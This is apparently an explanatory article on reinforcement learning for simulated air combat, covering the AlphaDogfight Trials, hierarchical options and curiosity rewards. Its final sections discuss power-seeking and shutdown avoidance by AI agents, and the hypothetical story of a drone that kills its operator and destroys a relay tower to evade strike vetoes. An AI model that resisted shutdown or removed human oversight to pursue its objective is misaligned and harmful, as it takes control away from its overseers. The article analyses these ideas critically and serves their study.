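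Self-play doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards, because two untrained agents that can barely fly will seldom hit each other, however well matched they are. APL therefore used curriculum learning, which starts the agent on an easier task. Each time the agent reaches the desired win ratio, the Coliseum moves it one stage closer to the full dogfight. DeMay and colleagues prefer this to reward shaping, which decides part of the solution in advance and which they consider prone to encouraging unintended behaviour. They think a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary.

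Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin used both. They started the two "shooter" policies in positions where one aircraft already had the other in its sights, and gave both aircraft ten times their normal health so that the shooting lasted longer. This gave the algorithm far more experience of the moments that decide a fight, though people had chosen which moments those were. A curriculum doesn't change the final objective, but it affects which tactics the agent finds early and therefore which ones it has a chance to refine.

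### How a variation becomes a tactic

A policy assigns probabilities to actions, so an agent in training doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose two aircraft are approaching nose to nose, and the agent flying one of them turns away 99% of the time and holds its course 1% of the time. When it holds its course, it gets off a shot and collects more reward than the critic predicted. The actual return minus the predicted return is the advantage, $\hat{A}$. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

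Heron Systems, the company that won the AlphaDogfight Trials, used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes these changes in small steps. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a common choice, the algorithm gains nothing by raising the probability of a good action more than 20% in one update. Even so, growth compounds. An action that starts at 1% and gains 20% per update passes 50% after 22 updates. Real progress is slower and less even, because luck affects every return, but training runs include a great many updates.

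A head-on attack takes more than one such decision. An agent that has learned to hold its course until the enemy is 2,000 feet away reaches positions it had rarely reached before. There it may hold on a little longer or correct its aim by a fraction of a degree, and those variations can also increase its reward, so each habit makes the next one possible. Copies of the agent with the same habits enter the pool of opponents, and the next version has to survive them too. After enough rounds, the agent performs a complete manoeuvre that no designer described and no single update contained.

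Some systems also vary the network's weights directly. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, which trains teams to fight beyond visual range, the program makes five randomly altered copies of the policy every 20 training episodes and tests each in ten rounds of combat. If the best copy earns clearly more reward than the current policy, the program blends its weights $\theta_{\text{elite}}$ into the current ones:

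$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta + \tau\,\theta_{\text{elite}}.$$

Ordinary updates only improve on what the agent already does, and in air combat they easily end in what the study calls simple tactical loops. Random changes to the weights are meant to get the agent out of such loops. A random change can alter the agent's behaviour in every situation at once, usually for the worse, so the program tests the copies before it uses one.

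### When self-play goes in circles

An agent that always beats its predecessor isn't necessarily getting better. For example, a head-on attack might beat a patient pursuit, a patient pursuit might beat an evasive style, and an evasive style might beat a head-on attack. An agent that trains only against its latest version will then switch from the head-on attack to evasion, then to pursuit, and then back to the head-on attack. It wins nearly every fight along the way but ends with the tactic it started with. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each tactic a single number. If the three tactics meet equally often, they all get the same rating.

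The pool of old opponents protects against this. Against equal numbers of all three tactics, each tactic wins a third of its fights, draws a third and loses a third, so none reaches a promotion threshold above one half. To get promoted, an agent has to find a tactic that works against the whole pool.

Real air-combat policies show some of this pattern. Pope and colleagues found that none of their low-level policies was best against every opponent and from every starting position. Their conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights in 100 against their most aggressive agents and 22 against their most defensive ones. Their aggressive shooter did better against the defensive agents, winning 22 in 100, than against the aggressive ones, where it won 19. These differences are small and don't amount to a full ring, but they mean the choice of opponents affects which policy looks better.

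An agent can also overfit to the one opponent it trains against, learning to exploit that opponent's habits and then failing against anyone without them. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes overfitting and forgetting how to beat past versions as well-known weaknesses of self-play, and sets out the two usual remedies. In fictitious self-play, each agent learns the best response to the whole mixture of strategies its opponent has used so far. This wastes time on opponents that are much too weak or too strong. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore uses past results to select challenging opponents more often, while still including the others occasionally.

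*AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade each other in simulation, followed the same sequence. Plain self-play led to "strategy collapse". With fictitious self-play, later pursuers tracked a wider range of past evaders, and later evaders survived better against earlier pursuers. The team then added prioritisation to help the drones learn more advanced tactics faster.

League play adds opponents that were developed differently from the agent. An agent that fights only its earlier versions encounters only the tactics they discovered, and they may all share a blind spot. Lockheed Martin trained its agent, PHANG-MAN, in a league of thirty opponents in addition to self-play. Training began with easy scripted opponents. When the agent was winning more often than it lost, the team added its earlier versions, its separate low-level policies, and agents meant to imitate those of rival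 teams. Once the agent had fought every opponent 100 times, the program gave it more fights against the harder ones. Each opponent's share of the fights was kept between 0.2% and 11.7%, so that the agent kept practicing what it had learned earlier and no single opponent dominated training.

Training against a varied pool of opponents has a drawback, because each fight against an old opponent leaves less training time against the agent's strongest current rival. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), which used a card game with hidden hands, agents that trained only against their current selves did slightly better than agents that trained against saved earlier versions, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points for those using PPO. Training was limited, and the paper notes that variety might improve robustness in longer runs. A card game is also very different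 from a dogfight, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger pool is always better.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA started the AlphaDogfight Trials in September 2019 to find out whether an algorithm could learn close-range air combat at all. The trials were preparation for Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme that was to end with AI flying full-size aircraft. Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, won against seven other teams, including Lockheed Martin. Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, told Janes that the company used reinforcement learning for everything from handling the aircraft to choosing tactics, while some competitors relied on expert systems or hybrids.

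The agents struggled just to fly at the first trial, in November 2019, according to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the finals. By the second trial, in January 2020, their flying looked to pilots a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard turns and positioning moves of a dogfight. The teams fought only APL's agents in both trials. They first fought each other in May, in an extra round that DARPA added when the pandemic delayed the finals.

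Darcey says in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Heron's agent had stopped improving with the company's first algorithm, soft actor-critic, so the company switched to PPO in about February or March. By early summer the other leading teams had caught up, and he doesn't know whether Heron would have won in June or July.

Heron's agent, Falco, trained for about five weeks in a league that Darcey compares to the one behind AlphaStar, the program that mastered StarCraft II. According to Aviation Week, the league had 102 agents. They differed in their reward structures, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Lead developer Benjamin Bell credits this variety for Falco's ability to beat any opponent it met.

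Reports of the trials differ on how much Falco practised. Aviation Week gives both "at least 4 billion training examples" and "billions of dogfights", but the second figure can't be right. Darcey told Overt Defense that the 4 billion are units of simulated time and that the agent had 31 years of flying experience. Four billion dogfights in 31 years would average a quarter of a second each. If every fight ran to the 300-second limit, 31 years would be enough for about 3.3 million. Many ended sooner, so the true number is probably in the millions or tens of millions. Darcey thought each unit was a tenth of a second, but 4 billion of those add up to less than 13 years, so either the units were longer or there were more of them.

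The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second. In the semi-finals on the third day, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 kills to 2 and Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Overall, Heron scored 213 kills and suffered 16 losses against computer opponents, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

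Falco's last opponent, call sign Banger, was a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. He flew from a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. They fought five times with guns only, from neutral positions at various altitudes, and Falco won all five without Banger getting a shot at it. In the first four fights, it killed him quickly as the aircraft met. Banger survived longer in the fifth by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight and taking the fight down towards the minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, below which an aircraft counted as destroyed. This was sensible because Heron's agents had gone through that floor in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, but the company had since trained them hard to avoid this.

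Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. A pilot with a 45% chance of winning each fight would still lose all five about one time in twenty. The fact that Banger never fired a shot and the results against the other agents are both better evidence of a large gap than the score. PHANG-MAN also beat a course graduate 5–0, so Falco's result was not a fluke.

### Why Falco flew straight at its opponents

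Falco's characteristic move was to turn towards the enemy at the start of the fight, attack head-on and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of colliding. Darcey says that nobody programmed this. Heron's reward depended mainly on how well the agent pointed its nose at the target and how far away the target was. Darcey says the team thinks the agents in the league became so good at conventional manoeuvring that many fights ended in draws. Agents that took a shot on the first pass began to win more often, and Heron kept the winners.

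This explanation fits the reward Heron built. As with PHANG-MAN's shooters, the agent got the same reward for pointing at the target from any side, so a head-on shot was as good as one from behind.

The scoring rules account for much of the rest. The damage rate rose steadily from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500 feet. Suppose two F-16s approach each other at a combined 1,500 feet per second. They cross the damage zone in 1.7 seconds. With perfect aim at closing speed $v$, the total damage is

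$$\int_0^{2500/v} \frac{vt}{2500}\,dt = \frac{1250}{v},$$

and three-quarters of it comes in the second half of the pass. An aircraft that turns away at 1,000 feet gives up 36% of the damage it could have done. One that holds its aim to 500 feet gets all of it, but is then a third of a second from a collision. There was nothing to gain inside 500 feet. The near misses look like a by-product of shooting for as long as shooting paid.

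A head-on pass is symmetrical, so it only makes sense for the side that aims better. If one aircraft's aim slips for the last three-tenths of a second in the damage zone, it does about a third less damage than the other. Bell says that in the final against Lockheed Martin, both aircraft were nose-on and doing damage, and Heron gained in the fractions of a second when its opponent drifted off target. He attributes Heron's steady aim to making control inputs about ten times a second, while most competitors seemed to make fifty. He told Aviation Today (2020) that the slower rate forced the agent to be sure of its path for the next three seconds.

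Such aim depended on the exact positions the simulator supplied. At 500 feet, the two-degree damage cone extends less than nine feet to either side of its centre, so a ten-foot error in the enemy's reported position could spoil the shot. No real radar is as exact as the simulator. APL designed Banger's display to give him matching information, but he had to read it and react.

Flying so close also carried little risk for the simulated aircraft. Pope and colleagues list two ways to lose a fight, gun damage and going below the minimum altitude. Their list doesn't include collisions or flying through debris. Pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other, partly because wreckage from a close kill can destroy the attacker's engine. Falco could lose only a simulated aircraft, and it avoided that only as far as its reward function penalized the loss.

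### What counts as a new tactic

Much of what the agents learned by themselves was already known to pilots. Pilots at the second trial recognised manoeuvres that are taught in any fighter course. This is not very surprising for Lockheed Martin's agent, since pilots had helped design a reward for getting behind the enemy. The rediscovery is more impressive for Heron's agent, Falco, because its reward was simpler. Darcey points out that when an opponent refused the head-on pass, Falco could turn with it, get behind it and shoot from there.

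The head-on gun attack wasn't new to humans either. US training rules forbid gun attacks at angles of more than 135 degrees, which implies that pilots already know how to make them. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, said that both aircraft routinely broke the distance and angle limits in the final match. The limits wouldn't apply in war, but Banger argued that following them in training gives pilots habits that an agent can exploit. He was uncomfortable pulling his aircraft into a position where it might hit something. He also said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot in real combat. Falco's precision was new, and so was its readiness to make the attack every time. One commentator, a weapons school graduate, called its aiming superhuman.

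Other tactics owe their existence to the simulator. Ganger and Leal's electronic-warfare agents received a reward only for winning or losing, and learned what the team calls a "bait-and-switch". An agent sets its transmitter to one radio band and its receiver to another. The opponent can jam only one band per turn, so it has to choose. The agent then retunes whichever end is on the jammed band, so that both ends use the clear one, and sends its message. The designers hadn't scripted this, and changing frequency to escape jamming is a real technique. This version of it, however, relies on the simulator's rule that the opponent can jam only one band per turn. (Exploiting an outright error in a simulator is a different matter and belongs with failures of the reward.)

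The tactics most likely to have been new to people come from situations in which people had little experience. In *Classifier systems in combat*, Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000) used a learning system based on genetic algorithms to find rules for what they call novel fighter manoeuvres. The system kept a population of if-then rules, favoured those that did well in simulated fights, and recombined them to produce new ones. Both aircraft adapted to each other, much as in later self-play. The manoeuvres were for advanced fighters at high angles of attack, with the nose pointing well away from the direction of flight. Most fighters of the time had little ability to fly this way, so few pilots could have worked out tactics for it. The claim of novelty is therefore plausible, but it rests on the researchers' own description and on simulated fights.

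More recent work on combat beyond visual range supports claims of novelty less than its vocabulary suggests. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, the pool of opponents begins with a rule-based expert from the researchers' laboratory, and a new policy enters the pool only after it beats that expert often enough. The agents choose from ten commands, which include turning, climbing, launching a missile and "notching", a standard way to evade radar by flying at right angles to it. The fixed list of commands and the promotion rule both make training faster, but they also limit what the agents learn. The agents can find new sequences and timings but can't invent a manoeuvre outside the list, and the promotion rule favours whatever works against one human-written script.

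*DRG-MAPPO* describes an "emergent bait-and-flank tactic" in a two-against-two fight. One aircraft flies on to draw enemy fire while the other swings round to attack from the side, a version of one of the oldest ideas in warfare. The tactic is emergent in the sense that nobody scripted the flight paths, though the system does assign its aircraft the roles of Leader and Supporter. The demonstration is a single recorded engagement against opponents that followed rules, so it can't establish how often the agents use the tactic or whether it would work against opponents that learn.

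Researchers could test whether the head-on attack, at least, depends on the simulator's rules. They could retrain the agent with errors in the enemy's reported position, a heavy penalty for collisions, debris after a kill, and a gun that fires bullets instead of a cone that does damage. If the agent still attacked head-on, the tactic would depend little on the original rules. If it went back to getting behind the enemy, Falco's signature move was mostly a good way to score points in the simulator. Adding these changes one at a time would also show which rule mattered most. Position errors are probably the best place to start because, by the calculation above, a few feet are enough to remove the aiming advantage that made a head-on pass worthwhile.

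## How agents come to pursue sub-goals

A head-on gun pass lasts about two seconds, so an agent can learn it from rewards that arrive almost immediately. Longer missions need sub-goals. A flight of fighters may have to get behind the enemy before it can shoot, and a force defending a coast may have to protect its sensors before it can find anything to attack. Agents acquire such sub-goals in four ways. Designers can supply them as ready-made behaviours. A higher-level policy can learn when to use each behaviour. An added reward for curiosity can make exploration a goal. Some sub-goals follow from the objective itself, because staying alive or keeping options open helps with almost any aim.

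When a sub-goal turns out badly, an engineer can use its source to decide whether to change the list of behaviours, the training of the higher-level policy, the curiosity reward or the objective.

### Behaviours that a policy can switch on

Researchers usually describe a ready-made behaviour as an option. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define it as a triple,

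$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy that controls the agent while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops in state $s$. A high-level policy $\mu(o \mid s)$ picks the option. In the simplest arrangement it then makes no further decision until the option has stopped, and it receives all the reward collected in the meantime as one sum:

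$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} r_{t+\tau-1},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps the option lasted. A fight of 300 control steps might shrink to 20 choices between options. If the agent then scores a kill, the algorithm has 20 decisions to share the credit among instead of 300.

However, a fixed set of options may exclude the best possible policy, which an agent that chooses every action can in principle represent. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot does not have to learn the motor control, but the skill fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

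### A commander with three options

Selmonaj and colleagues built an air-combat system in Switzerland that combines supplied sub-goals with learned choices. They defined three options, called engage, attack and defend, and trained each one separately for the F-16 and the A-4. The options have different rewards, but all three lose 5 points if the aircraft crashes, leaves the map or gets shot down, and 0.1 points for every shot they fire.

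Engage earns up to 0.05 per step for its position,

$$r_p = \sqrt{b_a\, b_t\, b_r\, b_d}.$$

Engage gets no reward for a kill. The position reward is a product of factors that each lie between 0 and 1, and it peaks when the aircraft is behind the enemy, points at it with wings level, and is within the gun's range of 3.5 kilometres. The factor for the aspect angle $\omega_a$, which measures how far the attacker is from the line behind the enemy's tail, is $b_a = e^{-(\omega_a/10^\circ)^2}$. Even if everything else is perfect, an error of 10 degrees in this angle cuts the position reward to 61% of its maximum, and an error of 20 degrees cuts it to 14%.

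The Attack policy earns between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with the most for a kill from behind, plus a looser version of the position reward. The Defend policy earns the change in the aircraft's distance from the enemy divided by the size of the map, which is potential-based shaping without the discount factor. Only the net change in distance counts, so flying from one side of the map to the other earns about 1 point in total, a fifth of the penalty for being shot down by the enemy.

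The commander, the policy that chooses among the options, has a much simpler reward. It gets 1 to 5 points for a kill, again depending on the angle, and loses 5 when its aircraft is destroyed. Selmonaj and colleagues kept the reward simple so that the commander could find its own strategy. The commander gets no points for a good position or for winning the battle. The reward still favors some tactics over others, because a kill from directly behind makes up for the loss of an aircraft, while a kill from the worst angle makes up for only a fifth of it.

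The team first trained the low-level policies in duels at four levels of difficulty. The policies began against a simple aircraft that flew to random points, then faced one that chased them and fired, then copies of themselves, and finally a mixture of policies from the third level. The team then froze these policies and trained the commanders in battles of three against three. A commander chose a new option after 15 steps or when an aircraft was destroyed, whichever came first. In the tests, the opponents used the same low-level policies but chose among them with fixed probabilities of 70% for attack, 20% for engage and 10% for defend. Each row of the table averages 1,000 battles.

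| Battle | Won | Drawn | Lost | Attack chosen | Engage chosen | Defend chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% | 3% | 7% | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% | 4% | 9% | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% | 6% | 11% | 72% | 21% | 7% |

In the smallest battles, the commander won nine times out of ten, even though its mix of options was close to its opponents' and both sides had equally skilled pilots. Its advantage must have come mostly from choosing the right option at the right moment, which is good evidence that a policy can learn when a supplied sub-goal is useful. However, Selmonaj and colleagues did not analyse which situations led to which option, so it remains unknown, for example, when the commander chooses to defend.

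### What the win rates leave open

The opponents came from the same training as the winners, and they made no tactical decisions of their own. A human pilot, or a commander trained elsewhere, would be a harder test. The team also made the test battles ten times as long as the training battles, because larger battles otherwise ended mainly in draws.

For comparison, the team trained a "flat" agent, a single network that had to both fly and choose tactics. It won 0% of its battles at every battle size and lost between 94% and 98%. The flat agent lacked the curriculum and league play as well as the hierarchy, so its failure can't show which component mattered. Selmonaj and colleagues left out an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, on the grounds that the flat agent already lacked all of them.

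In the study's own duels, the F-16 attack policy from the fourth level beat its third-level version in 64% of fights and lost 15%, which suggests that the extra training mattered a good deal. Training time may have differed too. Each low-level policy took about 10 hours to train at the first level and up to 30 at each later level, and each commander took up to 30. The six low-level policies and two commanders could have taken up to 660 hours of computing in total, and the study gives no figure for the flat agent. A flat agent trained through the same four levels would be a much better comparison.

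Selmonaj and colleagues also report that the commander became more cautious as battles grew, because attacks went from 76% of its choices to 77% and then 72%. For a second set of commanders, trained with the PPO algorithm on the same rewards and options, the attack share rose from 56% to 59% and then 61%. In the smallest battles, this second set attacked far less often than the first and won almost as many, 88%. A commander also observes only its own aircraft, two opponents and one friend, so it can't directly detect that it is in a battle of twenty aircraft. Its choices can reflect having more aircraft nearby, but describing a four-point shift as "caution" overstates the change.

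The researchers chose the options based on knowledge of real engagements. Earlier the same year, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a similar commander only two options, fight and escape, in a simulation without altitude. Neither commander could order an aircraft to act as a decoy, for example, unless one of the supplied behaviours happened to have that effect. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that fixed low-level policies may limit how well the system adapts to new situations.

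### A hierarchy that lost to a script

*Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Scotty Black's dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tried a deeper hierarchy in a wargame and got a much worse result. The board is 20 by 20 hexagons, and each side scores points for damaging the enemy and for holding cities. A commander assigns each manager an area of 10 by 10 hexagons, and the manager picks an objective of 5 by 5 hexagons inside it. Operators then move the individual units there and fight. The sub-goals are places on the map, and each level sets them for the level below.

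Every level had some scripted and some learned behaviours: seven for commanders, 12 for managers and 11 for operators. Each level chose among them using separate networks that predicted the final score each behaviour would lead to. In 10,000 games against a simple script called Pass-Agg, the full hierarchy averaged −948.6 points. Pass-Agg, playing against itself without a hierarchy, averaged 94.5.

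Black also tested partial versions, which show that most of the drop in score came from replacing the operators. With scripted commanders and managers, and Pass-Agg moving the units, the average was −151.7. When Black replaced only the operators with the full stock of 11 behaviours, it fell to −920.8. Replacing a scripted commander with the full stock of commander behaviours, in a hierarchy that already used the full stocks below it, lowered the average by only another 33 points.

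In tests of the operators alone on smaller boards, the best learned operator had beaten Pass-Agg's average score, and the networks that predicted operators' scores had explained 89% to 98% of the variation. Black suggests that the levels may have made conflicting decisions, and acknowledges tuning the components separately and never retuning them together. The learned managers had also trained with Pass-Agg operators and then had to direct units that behaved differently.

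That last point may explain part of the contrast with the Swiss system, whose commanders trained with the same frozen policies they would later use. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but a sub-goal only helps if the level below can achieve it and achieving it improves the final result. Black's best three-level version met these conditions simply, using scripts at every level that gave priority to cities. It averaged −8.8 and still lost to plain Pass-Agg by about a hundred points.

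### Options that training discovers

An algorithm can also learn the options themselves. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) specify only the number of options. Training then adjusts what each option does, when it stops and when the high-level policy chooses it, all to increase the same expected return, with no separate reward for reaching a sub-goal.

The rule for stopping depends on how good the current option $\omega$ is compared with the average over the options the high-level policy would choose:

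$$A_\Omega(s,\omega) = Q_\Omega(s,\omega) - V_\Omega(s).$$

Here $Q_\Omega$ is the value of continuing with $\omega$ in state $s$, and $V_\Omega$ is the value of choosing afresh. The update makes the option more likely to stop in that state if $Q_\Omega$ is lower than $V_\Omega$, and more likely to continue if it is higher.

Bacon and colleagues tried this in a standard maze of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and a third of its moves failed. With either four or eight options, the options tended to stop near the doorways, which people also regard as sensible sub-goals in this maze, though nobody had told the agent this. After 1,000 episodes, the team moved the goal to another room. On average over 350 runs, the agent recovered faster than two agents without options.

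The doorways illustrate how an agent can learn a sub-goal in training while its objective stays the same. They are about the easiest sub-goals to find, since any route between two rooms must pass through one. Air combat has no walls, and a useful intermediate position depends on where an opponent is and what it does next.

Learned options also tend to get shorter during training. If the high-level policy always chooses the best option, $V_\Omega(s)$ equals the highest $Q_\Omega$ available, and $A_\Omega$ can never be above zero. The updates can then make an option more likely to stop but never less likely, so options may shrink until each lasts a single step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) attributes this to the fact that single actions are enough to solve any such problem optimally. As a remedy, it describes a deliberation cost, a margin by which a new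 option has to beat the current one before replacing it. Designers therefore have to decide how large this margin should be, even if they leave the choice of sub-goals to training.

Klissarov and colleagues also warn that finding a hierarchy may take more experience and computing than solving the task without one, so it is mainly worthwhile when the agent can reuse the options in many tasks. Military designers have another reason to write options by hand. An officer can understand an order to "defend", but a learned option has no such name, and someone would have to work out its purpose from the agent's behaviour.

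### Curiosity as a reward

When mission rewards are rare, a curiosity reward gives the agent something else to learn from by paying it for being surprised. One network tries to predict the next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ from the present state and the agent's action, and the extra reward is the size of its error:

$$r^{\text{cur}}_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert.$$

The predictor keeps learning, so familiar situations gradually stop producing reward and the agent has to look for new ones. Exploration becomes a sub-goal that isn't stated in the mission.

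In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues report an experiment for the British Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. They trained three agents in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial wargame that several armed forces also use. One agent was trained on mission rewards, one on curiosity and one on both. In the scenario, a Red force of one frigate, six F-35s and four howitzers defended a stretch of coast against Blue tanks and a Blue frigate. If Red did nothing, Blue would capture the coast within an hour. After training, the team ran 500 test campaigns.

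The agent trained with both the mission and curiosity rewards won 85% of its campaigns. Chance and colleagues put its lead at 18% over the mission-only agent and 14% over the curiosity-only agent. If these are percentage points, the other two won about 67% and 71%. With 500 campaigns each, the four-point gap between those two could easily be random variation. The lead of the agent with both rewards is too large to explain that way, but each agent came from a single training run, and another run might have turned out differently.

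An agent with no reward for winning did surprisingly well. Curiosity may have favoured fighting, since combat changes the state in ways that are hard to predict. The mission reward may also have been poorly designed. It gave 5 points for an attack and 0.5 for a move, and its bonus for winning shrank by only 1 point per step, so an extra step spent attacking earned more than winning one step sooner. Chance and colleagues instead suggest that the mission-only agent lacked creativity, which also fits the results.

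The team limited the agents' curiosity because novelty-seeking does not inherently favor militarily useful novelty. A unit lost 10 points if it went more than two degrees of latitude or longitude from Red's starting positions, mainly to keep the F-35s in the relevant area. A unit that tried to enter impossible terrain, such as a ship steering onto land, got zero reward for that step so that it would not learn to explore the coastline.

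Randomness causes a further problem, which researchers call the "noisy TV" after an imagined agent that can't stop watching static. Combat outcomes in this wargame are partly random, so an agent might keep starting fights to earn curiosity reward for results it can't predict. The curiosity reward fell sharply during training, which suggests that randomness did not dominate it.

### Survival, resources and freedom of action

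Some sub-goals help with almost every objective, so an agent can come to pursue them without its designer specifying them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals unless their designers counteract these tendencies. One of his examples is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from playing. Philosophers call such sub-goals instrumental because the agent values them for what they lead to.

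Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy for reward function $R$. States that leave many futures open have more power, since a good future is more likely to be among them.

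Suppose a drone can either land and be switched off for good, or stay airborne and then settle permanently in one of three patrol areas. If the four final states have random rewards and the drone is optimised almost entirely for long-run reward, being switched off is the best outcome in one case out of four. In the other three, the best policy avoids it, although no reward function includes a term for survival. With 99 patrol areas, the best policy avoids shutdown in 99 cases out of 100. The theorems extend this counting argument to environments with suitable symmetries, which often arise where the agent can be shut down or destroyed.

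The result depends on conditions that a real combat agent may not meet. It concerns optimal policies, which training seldom finds. The agent also has to look far enough ahead. PHANG-MAN's steering policies have a short horizon, so they have almost no incentive to preserve their options for later in the mission. Designers also choose reward functions deliberately rather than at random. If they give enough reward for landing when ordered to, the best policy is to land, however many patrol areas there are.

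J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, tested the broader claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that agents with randomly chosen desires would be somewhat biased towards preserving those desires, keeping choices open and leaving less to chance. He found no comparable general bias towards self-preservation or acquiring resources, and concluded that the case for expecting catastrophe from such biases is weak at best. Turner himself has also questioned how much theorems about optimal policies reveal about trained ones. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it but doesn't necessarily produce an agent that aims at reward. A policy may have learned to dodge missiles in the situations it met without having a general aim of staying alive.

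Survival in existing combat agents is also hard to attribute to this mechanism. Selmonaj and colleagues subtract 5 points for a lost aircraft, so their agents have a direct reason to survive. They would have to remove the penalty to find out whether survival would emerge without it. An agent might still learn to avoid destruction, because a destroyed aircraft could not earn anything from later kills.

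In another, simpler simulation by Chance and colleagues, Red aircraft had to stop Blue armour from capturing two bridges. Red's reward function gave 1 point for each Blue unit destroyed, gave surviving units 1 more for destroying all the armour, and subtracted a little for each step. The trained agent won 91% of its campaigns, compared with 27% for a human-written plan. Red also had a satellite that could detect every unit as long as its ground station survived, and Blue had a strike aircraft ordered to destroy the station. Maps of Red's movements showed its fighters gathering where they could destroy that aircraft. Chance and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to protect the station because campaigns with satellite information went better.

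No reward was tied to the station, so this would be a real instrumental sub-goal. But shooting down the strike aircraft earned a point, as did destroying any other Blue unit, so the fighters might have gone there for the point. Removing the reward for that aircraft, or making the satellite useless, would distinguish between the two explanations.

A second behaviour in the same scenario is harder to explain by direct reward. Red's aircraft for suppressing air defences waited at the edge of the enemy's range until they could all engage together. Waiting earned no reward and brought a small penalty at every step, so any benefit had to come from what happened afterwards. Chance and colleagues saw this in replays and don't report how often it happened.

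The same penalty can make survival a disadvantage, depending on the numbers in the reward function. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per step and stops when a unit is destroyed. A unit with 200 steps left would lose 2 points by surviving, so if its expected reward from kills and victory were less than that, dying early would give it a higher return.

### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story about a military agent with a dangerous sub-goal describes an experiment that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (Defense One, 2023) quotes the society's summary of his talk, which describes a simulated drone tasked with destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike. In his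 account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator, whose refusals kept it from earning points. When the trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the refusals.

The story spread quickly, but Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said on 2 June that the service had conducted no such simulation (Air Force Times, 2023). Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken, and its correction, quoted by PolitiFact, describes the story as a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He still maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome."

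The story works well as a thought experiment about instrumental reasoning. Nobody in it rewards the drone for attacking its own side, but the attacks remove an obstacle to its objective. Penalizing one way of removing that obstacle leaves the other open because the reward function doesn't include the tower, just as the one in the earlier example didn't include the airliner.

In the story, the drone has a reason to attack its operator or the communications tower only under particular rules. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth 1 point, and the operator would forbid strikes on three. A drone that obeys earns 7 points. If the software blocks a strike after a "no" but allows one when it receives no answer, a drone that destroys the tower can earn 10. A penalty of more than 3 points for killing the operator would remove the incentive to do that, but not the incentive to destroy the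 tower. If the software instead requires a "yes" for every strike, destroying the tower reduces the drone's score from 7 to 0. The drone also gains nothing by attacking the operator or the tower if forbidden strikes earn no points, or if it can ignore a "no".

A story can't show whether an agent would learn such a strategy in training, or how often. Even under the first set of rules, the agent would have to attack the tower by chance during training and then strike forbidden sites, often enough for the algorithm to connect the two. That requires a simulator with a tower, a working chain of permission and weapons that can hit friendly targets. An agent that plans ahead with a model of the world might work out the connection without having tried it. Omohundro had this kind of agent in mind. A frozen policy like those of the Swiss pilots has no such planning step. If its simulator contained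 no operator, it could still attack one by mistake, but it would not have learned to do so to escape a veto.

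## How separate agents learn to act together

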